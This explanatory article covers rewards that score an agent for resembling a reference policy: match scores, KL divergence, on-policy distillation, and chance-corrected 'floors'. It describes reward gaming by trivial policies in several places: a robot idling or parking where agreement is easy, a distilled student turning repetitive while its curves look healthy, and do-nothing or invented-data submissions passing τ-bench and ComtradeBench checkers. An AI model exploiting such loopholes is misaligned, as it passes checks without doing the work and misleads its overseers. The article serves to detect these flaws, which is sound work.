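# Rewarding agents for similarity to a reference policy: trivial scores, clamped baselines and sparse gates

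## What it means to reward an agent for resembling a reference policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as winning a game or working out a sum correctly. A designer can also reward the agent for similarity to a reference, such as a recording of a person walking, a log of an expert's decisions, a stronger language model or a file of correct answers. These similarity rewards are common in robotics and in the training of language models, but an agent can often earn much of the reward while ignoring its situation.

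The agent is the learner. At each step it sees a state, which describes how its world stands at that moment, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, for which OpenAI's *Part 1* of an introductory course gives "trajectory" and "rollout" as other names. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Most formulas shrink the rewards that come later:

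$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. Liu, in *0. RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, puts the effective horizon at roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away still has substantial weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is about ten steps, and with $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. No rewards arrive after an episode ends, so a final state has a value of zero.

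The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is the whole response.

A reference policy is the policy an agent is compared against. Sometimes the designer can query it directly, as with a teacher model that gives a probability for any token in any context. More often the designer has only a record of its behavior. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the record contains the expert's states but not its actions. The paper's example is a dancer, who can demonstrate a routine but cannot report the muscle activations behind it. The information available about the reference policy largely determines which similarity score a designer can use.

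### Ways to score similarity

The simplest score compares actions:

$$r = 1 \text{ if } a = a_{\text{ref}}, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

If the expert turned left at a junction, the agent earns 1 for turning left and 0 for anything else. The analysis of DAgger, an older imitation method, counts errors in the same 0-or-1 way. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert treats DAgger as the ancestor of much current practice. *DeepTool* (2026) applies the idea of rewarding agreement with an expert to a language model that calls outside tools. Its reward compares the model's action at each step with the expert's, but not the reasoning before the action.

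Text rarely matches exactly, so Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a graded version. They cut an expert's solution into steps, let the model think and then write the next step, and score that step as $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of elements that match the expert's step and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. The score runs from 0 to 1, and badly formatted output gets −1. Counted by characters, the wrong answer "x = 4" scores 0.8 against an expert's "x = 5", because four characters match and the combined length is ten.

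Where the record holds states, the score is a distance. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, rewarded simulated characters for staying close to recorded motions, with an exponential that turns distance into a number between 0 and 1. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use the same shape on real humanoid robots:

$$r = \exp(-\bar e / \sigma^2)$$

The term $\bar e$ is the squared error averaged over the tracked parts of the body, and $\sigma$ is the error size the designer regards as normal. For body position, *PHUMA* (2025), a paper on a dataset of humanoid motion, lists a $\sigma$ of 0.3. If every part is 0.1 metres out of place, the robot earns 0.89; at 0.3 metres it earns 0.37, and at 0.6 metres 0.02. *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026) still uses this form, summing such terms over joint positions, velocities and orientations.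 Diwan and colleagues replace the hand-written distance with a network trained on the expert's motion to output how close a given movement is to it.

A reference that can supply probabilities allows a third score, the log-probability of the agent's action under the reference:

$$r = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

If the reward is the natural logarithm of an action's probability under the reference policy, an action with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.61. With a finite set of actions, this reward is never above zero.

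The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. It is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and positive otherwise, so a designer pays out its negative. Its value depends on the order of the two policies:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

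$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Forward KL averages over the reference's actions, while reverse KL averages over the agent's. Suppose a reference driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and never drives straight at it. An agent that always passes on the left has a reverse KL of 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never passes on the right, as the driver often does. An agent that goes left, right and straight ahead with equal probability has a forward KL of only 0.41, but its reverse KL is infinite because it sometimes drives straight at the obstacle, which the driver never does.

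Forward KL pushes an agent to cover everything the reference policy might do, while reverse KL lets it settle on one part of that behaviour. Lambert uses the standard labels, mass-covering and mode-seeking, and points out that the direction depends on which model supplies the samples. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's texts minimises forward KL, while training on the student's own texts leads to reverse KL.

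The last score turns the log-probability around. The reference is now a stored answer, and the score is the probability that the model in training gives to it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let a model write its reasoning and an answer, cut the answer out, put the stored one in its place and read off the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each of its tokens. The reward is the mean:

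$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{i \in y^*} p_i$$

where $y^*$ is the stored answer and $|y^*|$ its length in tokens. They chose the mean over the product because one unusual word can wreck a product. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 the mean is 0.54, and if the first rises to 0.05 the mean barely moves, to 0.55. The product goes up fivefold.

### Where the score goes

Similarity can be the whole reward. Peng and colleagues trained many of their characters on imitation alone. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running language models, describes a mode for training them in which the task reward is zero and every update comes from comparing the student with a teacher. In its first experiment, this was enough for the student to learn the teacher's habit of shorter reasoning without losing performance.

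Similarity to the reference can also be one term among several in the reward. Peng and colleagues use $\omega^I r^I + \omega^G r^G$, where the first term rewards imitation and the second rewards achieving a goal. For example, a character learns to throw a ball at a chosen target while still moving like the recorded pitcher. The weights $\omega^I$ and $\omega^G$ set the trade-off between style and accuracy.

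The third use is a penalty on some other reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this the canonical reward for language models. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent is penalized for moving away from it. The penalty is meant to keep the agent near behaviour that people already trust while it learns from the task reward. A perfect match is not the goal, since a model that never changed would incur no penalty but learn nothing. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

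One reason designers reward similarity is that the reward they really want is hard to write down. In work on natural movement, Peng and colleagues recount that rewards for forward progress or steady speed often produced flailing limbs and lopsided gaits. Penalties on effort or impact took a lot of human insight to design and often brought only modest gains. Rewarding the agent for resembling a motion capture clip avoids most of that work. Yu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with open-ended questions, where correct answers can be worded in so many ways that they consider a rule-based checker impossible to build.

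Rewarding similarity also gives feedback at every step. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines that helped to popularise the method, a model rewarded only for its final answer learns that "21" is wrong, but not whether it made the mistake in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. On hard problems, a reward for the final answer may provide no information. Many current algorithms grade each attempt against the average of a group of attempts, so if all of them fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing. Deng and colleagues designed their step-by-step score for these problems.

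Token-by-token grading by a teacher can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team, who took one partly trained model and continued training it separately with each method. Reinforcement learning brought it to 67.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 17,920 hours of GPU time, while the teacher's grading brought it to 74.4% after 1,800 hours.

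### The reward in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is the technique behind that second figure. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model, usually a larger or better-trained one, scores each token in it. For a token $a$ chosen in state $s$ the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_S(a \mid s),$$

with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. A token to which the teacher gives probability 0.6 and the student 0.2 earns log 3, or +1.10. With the two probabilities exchanged it earns −1.10.

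The formula comes from a goal for whole responses. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) starts from the reverse KL between the student's distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ and the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)\right]$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

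$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the cost of one token, and the reward is that cost with its sign changed. At any single state, the average reward over the tokens that the student might choose is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}[r(s,a)] = \sum_a \pi_S(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

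If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible tokens and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the reward is +0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. The student picks each token half the time, so its average reward is −0.51, which is the negative reverse KL.

The reward contains the student's own probability, which changes during training, whereas reinforcement learning normally treats a reward as a fixed number. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives a short proof that this reward can still be treated as fixed. The product rule splits the gradient of the reverse KL into one part that holds the log-ratio fixed and another that follows its change. The second part is $\sum_a \pi_S \nabla \log \pi_S = \nabla \sum_a \pi_S$, which is zero because the sum always equals 1. A single sampled token therefore gives an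 unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the gradient at its position. A program could instead compare the two models over the full vocabulary, or over the student's most likely tokens, but *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes the single-sample version as the most widely adopted. Comparing the full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation.

One approximation remains, which is to ignore a token's effect on later states and hence on later rewards. An exact gradient for the whole response would credit each token with that effect. Thinking Machines ignores it by setting the discount factor to zero, and found no gain in practice from higher values. *Finding the Evidence* in effect does the same by multiplying each token's log-ratio by the gradient for that token alone.

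Including the student's own log-probability in the reward changes what the agent learns. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the objective into the expected log-probability under the teacher plus the student's entropy, a measure of how widely the student spreads its choices. Suppose again that the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward is the teacher's log-probability alone, a student that always picks the first token averages −0.11, which is higher than the −0.33 averaged by a student that copies the teacher's proportions exactly. With the entropy term, the exact copy scores 0, the highest average possible, while the other student stays at −0.11.

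Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always goes with behaviour that has high probability under the teacher. A low value doesn't guarantee good text, however. Cui and colleagues trained one student whose answers became overlong and repetitive while its reward curves looked healthy.

An agent can also score well by doing nothing if the reference policy is idle most of the time. For example, a robot might learn from a worker on a packing line who mostly stands and waits for the next carton. Whether the reward measures agreement of actions or closeness of posture, a robot that stands still at the bench scores well for most of the shift, so most of its reward comes from waiting. The reaching and lifting that the designer wanted it to learn fill only a few steps of the recording. A robot that tries them early in training, at the wrong moment or clumsily,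 can score lower than one that stands still.

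## How much a policy that ignores its situation can score

Suppose the robot on the packing line has four actions: wait, move left, move right and pick up a carton. The reference policy takes exactly one of them in each state. Across all states, it waits 70% of the time and takes each of the others 10% of the time. The robot earns 1 when its action matches the reference policy's and 0 otherwise.

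Suppose also that the robot's actions don't affect how often each state occurs. A robot that always waits, whatever the state, agrees with the reference in 70% of states and scores 0.70. A robot that picks actions at random in the reference's overall proportions scores 0.52, because its waits match the reference's in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of states and each of the other three actions adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Choosing among the four actions with equal probability gives 0.25.

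All three policies are state-independent, meaning that the state has no influence on what they do. The floor of a similarity reward is the highest score that any state-independent policy can reach on it. Here the floor is 0.70, and no cleverer mixture of actions can raise it. If a policy takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$ in every state, and state $s$ turns up with probability $p(s)$, the expected score is

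$$\sum_a q(a) \left[ \sum_s p(s)\, r(a,s) \right].$$

The bracket is the average reward for always taking action $a$. The whole expression is a weighted average of these brackets, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry. So

$$\text{floor} = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\, r(a,s).$$

A designer can estimate how much a policy that ignores its situation can score by scoring each constant action against every step in a log of the reference's behaviour and keeping the highest average.

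With a graded score, the best constant action may be one that the reference never takes, and a wider tolerance raises the score that a constant action can earn. Consider again a driver who passes an obstacle one metre to the left in half of the states and one metre to the right in the other half. Let the agent earn $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$ for being $d$ metres from the driver's path. If $\sigma$ is 1 metre, always passing on the left earns 0.51 on average and driving straight at the obstacle earns 0.37. If $\sigma$ is 2 metres, passing on the left earns 0.68, but driving straight earns 0.78 because it is always one metre from the driver's path.

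### Correcting agreement for chance

Statisticians know this problem from comparing two people who sort the same cases into categories. Two doctors who call almost every scan normal will agree most of the time, even if neither looks closely. In machine learning, *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) describes the "accuracy paradox", in which an uninformed model gets a flattering score by guessing the commonest class. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

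$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. $p_e$ is the sum, over all actions, of the share of states in which the agent takes the action times the share in which the reference takes it. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for two-class prediction, describes $p_e$ as the agreement expected after randomly shuffling the agent's actions among the states.

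For the robot that always waits, $p_o$ is 0.7 and $p_e$ is 1 × 0.7, so kappa is 0. Both values are 0.52 for the robot that copies the overall proportions and 0.25 for the uniform robot, so kappa is 0 for them too. Shuffling the answers of a policy that ignores the state makes no difference on average. For this reason, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) says that kappa corrects completely for chance.

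Kappa differs from a comparison with the floor because it calculates chance agreement separately for each agent. Suppose a robot always matches the reference when the reference moves or picks up. When the reference waits, the robot waits only three times in seven and otherwise chooses one of the other actions at random. It agrees in 60% of the states, which is less than a robot that does nothing. However, its chance agreement is only 0.28, so its kappa is 0.44, which correctly reflects that it has learned something about the line. Under a reward for plain agreement, it would still earn more by always waiting.

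Kappa can also look low when one action dominates, even when agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this effect as a paradox. Suppose a reference waits in 96% of states and picks up in the other 4%. A robot agrees with it 95% of the time but makes only one in four of its pick-ups. Kappa is then 0.26. That low figure is useful for judging an imitator, because a robot that always waited would agree 96% of the time.

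### The floor under KL divergence

A reward based on KL divergence does not average over actions in this simple way, so the best state-independent policy can be a mixture. Take the forward order first. The loss of a state-independent policy $q$, averaged over states, is

$$\sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{q(a)}.$$

Let $\bar\pi(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ be the average of the reference's action distributions. Dividing and multiplying by $\bar\pi(a)$ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

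$$\sum_s p(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \bar\pi\big) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The first part does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q = \bar\pi$ and positive otherwise. The best state-independent policy is therefore the average policy $\bar\pi$, and its loss is the first part. This loss is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the reference's choices depend on the state. It equals the entropy of the average policy minus the reference's entropy averaged over states.

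In the running example the reference has no randomness within a state, so its entropy there is zero and the mutual information is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

If the reward is the negative of the loss, the floor is −0.94 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The average policy has a loss of 0.36 in each state where the reference waits and 2.30 in each of the others. Uniform choice has a loss of 1.39 in every state. Always waiting, which sets the floor for plain agreement, has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to actions that the reference takes.

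The result is an old one in information theory. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) built a reinforcement learning method on it in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*. Their agent sees the state and works for a task reward, but is penalised for departing from a distribution over actions that ignores the state. That distribution is adjusted to keep the penalty small, which makes it the average of the agent's own behaviour and makes the penalty the mutual information. Their agent corresponds to the reference policy here. In one test, on an 8 × 8 grid, the agent had to move left exactly once to reach its goal. It learned to do so, although the average policy gives that move little weight. An imitator that never moved left could match every other step of the route and still fail to reach the goal.

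Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained such "default" policies alongside agents. In one experiment, the agent chose among 648 actions in 30 tasks set in three-dimensional virtual environments. One default policy, which saw neither the current state nor past actions, learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. Agents penalised for departing from this policy learned better than agents encouraged to choose actions uniformly at random, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers returned to a small, hand-picked set of actions.

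Another of their experiments shows where a policy with limited information falls short. A simulated four-legged robot walked from target to target, while its default policy sensed only the robot's body and not the targets. The divergence between the two policies was low between targets and jumped near each one, where the robot had to stop and turn. The running example is similarly uneven, since the 30% of states in which the reference does something other than wait account for 0.69 of the 0.94 nats.

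Mutual information also shows how little an agent needs to know about its situation to beat the floor. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that trading reward against information is the same problem as rate-distortion theory, which deals with sending a signal through a limited channel. For the running example, a standard formula from that theory gives the least information about the state that an agent needs for an error rate $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.3:

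$$I(\varepsilon) = 0.94 + \varepsilon \ln \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) \ln (1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln 3$$

A policy needs no information about its situation to score at the floor, where its error rate is 0.3. Agreement of 0.80 takes 0.22 nats, agreement of 0.90 takes 0.51, and going from 0.90 to 1 takes another 0.43. A robot that agrees in 80% of states may therefore be using less than a quarter of the information in the reference's choices. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* applies the same trade-off to people, who lean towards actions useful in many states when they have little capacity to tell the states apart.

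The reverse order puts the state-independent policy first:

$$\sum_s p(s) \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \sum_a q(a) \log q(a) - \sum_a q(a) \sum_s p(s) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

The last sum is an average of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a geometric mean. Write $g(a) = \prod_s \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{p(s)}$ for that mean and $Z = \sum_a g(a)$ for its total, which is usually less than 1. The loss then becomes

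$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, g/Z) - \log Z.$$

The minimum is $-\log Z$, and the policy that reaches it is $g/Z$, the geometric mean rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy (2026) derive both results in *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging*, for robots that have been out of contact and must merge their separate maps of where a target might be. They call the forward order "zero-avoiding" and the reverse order "zero-forcing". In the reverse order, if any one map gives a location zero probability, the merged map does too.

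In the running example, every action has probability zero in some state, so zero-forcing rules out every action. Every geometric mean is therefore zero, and every state-independent policy has an infinite loss. The floor is finite only if the reference has some randomness. Suppose the reference gives its chosen action a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The losses, in nats, are then as follows.

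| State-independent policy | Share of waiting | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 100% | infinite | 1.40 |
| Rescaled geometric mean | 84% | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Average of the reference | 68% | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| Uniform choice | 25% | 1.22 | 2.08 |

The best policy waits 84% of the time under reverse KL, compared with 68% under forward KL. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes a general tendency that fits this result: geometric means are more concentrated than plain averages. A designer who trains with reverse KL should therefore expect an agent that mostly waits to wait even more than it would under forward KL.

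The reverse floor also depends heavily on probabilities that hardly affect the reference's behaviour. If each action that the reference avoids has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the best state-independent policy waits 95% of the time and its loss rises from 1.23 to 2.03, while the forward loss rises only from 0.81 to 0.92. Designers often add a small minimum probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and in the reverse order the size of that minimum largely sets the floor. The minimum can also distort the distributions. Abdelnaby and colleagues calculate that a minimum of 0.00001 in each cell of a 10,000-cell map takes up 10% of the total probability.

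### When the agent chooses the states

So far the states have arrived in fixed proportions, but a real robot's actions affect which states it reaches, and its score depends on those states. Suppose cartons never reach a parking bay beside the line, and the reference policy would wait if it were there. A robot that starts in the bay and always waits agrees with the reference at every step, so it scores 1.0, the same as a perfect imitator working on the line.

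The floor therefore has to use the states that the trivial policy itself brings about:

$$\text{floor} = \max_q \sum_s d_q(s) \sum_a q(a)\, r(a,s)$$

where $d_q(s)$ is the share of time that an agent following $q$ spends in state $s$. With fixed states, $d_q$ was simply $p$.

A trivial policy can also turn a demanding situation into an easy one. Suppose the line halts after a carton has lain untouched for 20 steps, and the reference waits at a halted line. A robot that always waits is wrong for 20 steps and right from then on. In a 1,000-step episode that begins with a carton in front of it, the robot scores 0.98. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the early mistakes more weight, which lowers the weighted average to 0.82. The designer cannot work out either figure from the fact that the reference waits 70% of the time. The designer has to know how the line responds to a robot that does nothing,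 and the direct way to find out is to run one.

In the parking bay, a robot that always waits has a forward KL of zero, so 0.94 nats is no longer a lower limit on the loss either. The same robot's loss is infinite over the line's usual mix of states. The limit is the mutual information between the state and the reference's action, which depends on which states are counted and how often, and it is zero in the bay.

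Finding the best trivial policy is also harder when states depend on the agent, because a random mixture of actions can then beat every constant action. The best constant action is easy to find, since there are few to compare and each can be evaluated by deleting all the other actions and seeing what happens. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) studies state-independent policies, which it calls "blind" controllers.

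A small example adapted from one of their proofs shows how. A robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, each step inside a room carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot can leave the first room only by moving left and the second only by moving right. If it always moves left, its total discounted penalty is 1 when it starts in the first room and 10 when it starts in the second, because it never leaves, so the average is 5.5. If it chooses its direction by a coin toss at every step, it eventually leaves either room, and the average penalty is 1.82.

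Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best mixture is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their proof, each action leads to its own state, so the mixture of actions also determines how often the agent visits each state. For a robot with four actions, a designer can still try many mixtures in simulation. The true floor is at least the best score found this way, and may be higher.

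The same difficulty appears in other fields. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, combines several experts' models of a changing quantity, such as a price, into one. The best combination can be worked out one state at a time if disagreements are weighted by the experts' own states. If they are weighted by the combined model's states instead, the calculation has to look ahead, because that model can steer away from future disagreement. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a related problem in recommendation systems, where a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing which users it makes predictions for.

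This weakness appears when the reference responds to the agent's own state, as a queried expert or a teacher model does. It does not appear if the designer compares the robot at step 200 with frame 200 of a recording, because the recording advances whatever the robot does. If the discount factor is zero, the robot gets no credit for having moved to an easy state, so training does not directly push it towards the parking bay. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. For the robot, raising the discount factor above zero is such a change.

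An uneven mix of actions is the easier problem to correct, because the designer can measure it in advance from the reference's log. One remedy is to give a larger reward for matching rare actions, just as balanced accuracy gives more weight to examples from rare classes. If the reward for a match is 1 divided by four times the action's frequency, matching a wait earns 0.36 and matching any other action earns 2.5. A policy that always repeats one action then averages 0.25 on the line, whichever action it repeats, while a perfect imitator averages 1.

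These weights are correct only for the states from which the designer calculated them. They reduce the parked robot's reward to 0.36 per step. But if one carton is too heavy to lift and the reference keeps trying to pick it up, a robot that stays beside this carton and repeats the same action earns 2.5 per step, far more than a perfect imitator earns on the line.

Subtracting a constant from the plain agreement score does not help either. The parked robot and a perfect imitator on the line both agree with the reference all the time, so subtracting 0.70 leaves each with an average of 0.30 per step, and any constant that reduces one score to zero does the same to the other. Kappa also fails, because it gives the parked robot a perfect 1 with the chance agreement of 0.70 from the line, and is zero divided by zero with the chance agreement from the bay. The parked robot and the imitator differ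 in where they are, which a score for agreement of actions does not measure. A designer can detect the problem by checking what the reference does in the states that the agent visits. If the reference always waits in those states but waits only 70% of the time in its own work, the agent has found a place where agreement is easy.

The designer can also prevent the agent from choosing where it is scored by using only states from the reference's log. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes a similar simplification for the average policy, which is easier to calculate over a fixed distribution of states than over one that shifts with the agent. With fixed states, the floor for agreement is 0.70 again. However, the robot gets no guidance in the states that its own mistakes lead to, such as standing over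 a dropped carton that the reference would never have dropped. DAgger was designed to give the learner the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches by itself, but using those states also allows a robot to earn full marks in a parking bay.

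## Testing a score with agents that do nothing or see nothing

A designer can estimate the floor before training by running very simple agents through the real reward code. The simplest agent does nothing. Others repeat a single action, with one run for each action, or sample actions with the same overall frequencies as the reference policy. The remaining tests take an agent that normally uses observations and either shuffle those observations among the steps or replace them with blanks.

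These agents should act in the real environment, from the same starting states the learner will face. If one episode in a hundred starts in the parking bay, where the reference would always wait, the packing robot that always waits averages 0.703 instead of 0.70. This difference is easy to miss, but a learner that learns to reach the bay can get the full score in every episode. The designer should therefore record the score for each starting state as well as the mean.

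Shuffling an agent's observations measures something different from blanking them. Shuffling needs an agent that has already learned something, such as a rough imitator trained on the reference's log. It preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks the link with the state, so the average score that remains is the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa. Suppose a robot always waits, except that it picks up a carton one time in five when the reference would. It agrees with the reference 72% of the time, and 69% when its observations are shuffled, so almost none of its score depends on what it sees.

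For the blank test, the designer trains a new agent on blank observations only. Training searches for the best blind policy, including mixtures of actions the designer may not have thought to try. Feeding blanks to an agent trained on normal observations is less informative, because a network can behave erratically on inputs absent from its training.

A language model has too many possible constant answers to test them all, but the designer can try an empty reply, a refusal and a few stock answers. The designer can also rank sampled rollouts by reward before training to see what kinds of behaviour score highly.

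The scores are easier to compare on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the score the reference policy earns from the same code. On the packing line, with states in their usual proportions, the floor is 0.70 and the ceiling is 1.

| Agent | Agreement | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0.70 | 0 |
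| Always picks up | 0.10 | −2.0 |
| Samples the reference's overall proportions | 0.52 | −0.6 |
| Perfect imitator with shuffled observations | 0.52 | −0.6 |
| Best agent trained on blanks | 0.70 | 0 |
| Perfect imitator | 1.00 | 1 |

With a floor of 0.7 and a ceiling of 1, an agreement of 0.85 normalises to 0.5. If the reference is a person who repeats their own choices only 95% of the time, the ceiling drops to 0.95 and 0.85 normalises to 0.6. When the floor and ceiling are close together, normalising magnifies small errors. For a reference that waits in 96% of states, an error of 0.01 in the raw score moves the normalised score by 0.25, so the report should include the raw scores too.

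The formula also works for forward KL, where the floor on the packing line is −0.94 nats and the ceiling is 0. It fails for reverse KL when the reference never varies, because the score then has no finite floor. A designer who avoids this by giving unused actions a small probability should report that probability.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

Published audits of this kind mostly concern benchmarks, but a benchmark's checker becomes a reward when someone trains on it. In τ-bench, a language model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and edits a database. The checker compares the final database with a reference outcome and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text.

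Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on the language model GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The passes come from requests that the agent should refuse. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, and the checker requires no particular reply, so an agent that never reads the request also passes.

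Repeating the test doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's score. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all $k$ attempts, which is meant to reward reliability. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any $k$. An agent that solved each task with probability 0.6, independently on each attempt, would have a pass^4 of 13%.

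Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it has. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks where the required text was short, such as "4", and the checker accepted any reply containing it. The floor on τ-bench is therefore at least this high, and testing only a do-nothing agent would have understated it.

A later audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), fed an empty record of actions through τ-bench's released reward function. The empty record passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, compared with the 6.0% reported by Zhu and colleagues. Neither paper explains the gap. Seven passes out of 115 would be 6.1%, not 6.0%, so the earlier audit may have used a different set or version of the tasks. Both audits trace the passes to tasks that require no change to the database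 and no particular reply.

The same reward function does respond to mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful attempt, it scored 1. After they corrupted one database entry, it scored 0, and an attempt with a wrong answer also scored 0. A reward function can reject wrong work and still pass an agent that does nothing, so a designer has to test both cases.

### Invented data and fixed rules

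An empty submission can also be a poor guide to the floor. Zhang and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result with a description and a log. The original scorer gave 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy description and log, which suggests that only about a third of the scale measures the work.

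A file of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The scorer checked the format and the agent's account of its own work, but did not compare the records with the true ones. Because the floor equals the ceiling, the normalised score is zero divided by zero.

They fixed this by scoring the submitted records against the true set with F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent found. Invented records then score 0 and correct ones score 1.

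A script with no language model is another useful control. On ComtradeBench's published leaderboard, such a script scored 96.8, while two leading models both scored 97.5. The surrounding software handled retries, duplicates and submission for every model, which left the models little to decide. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the scorer alone left seven models tied. The models separated fully only when they also had to handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves.

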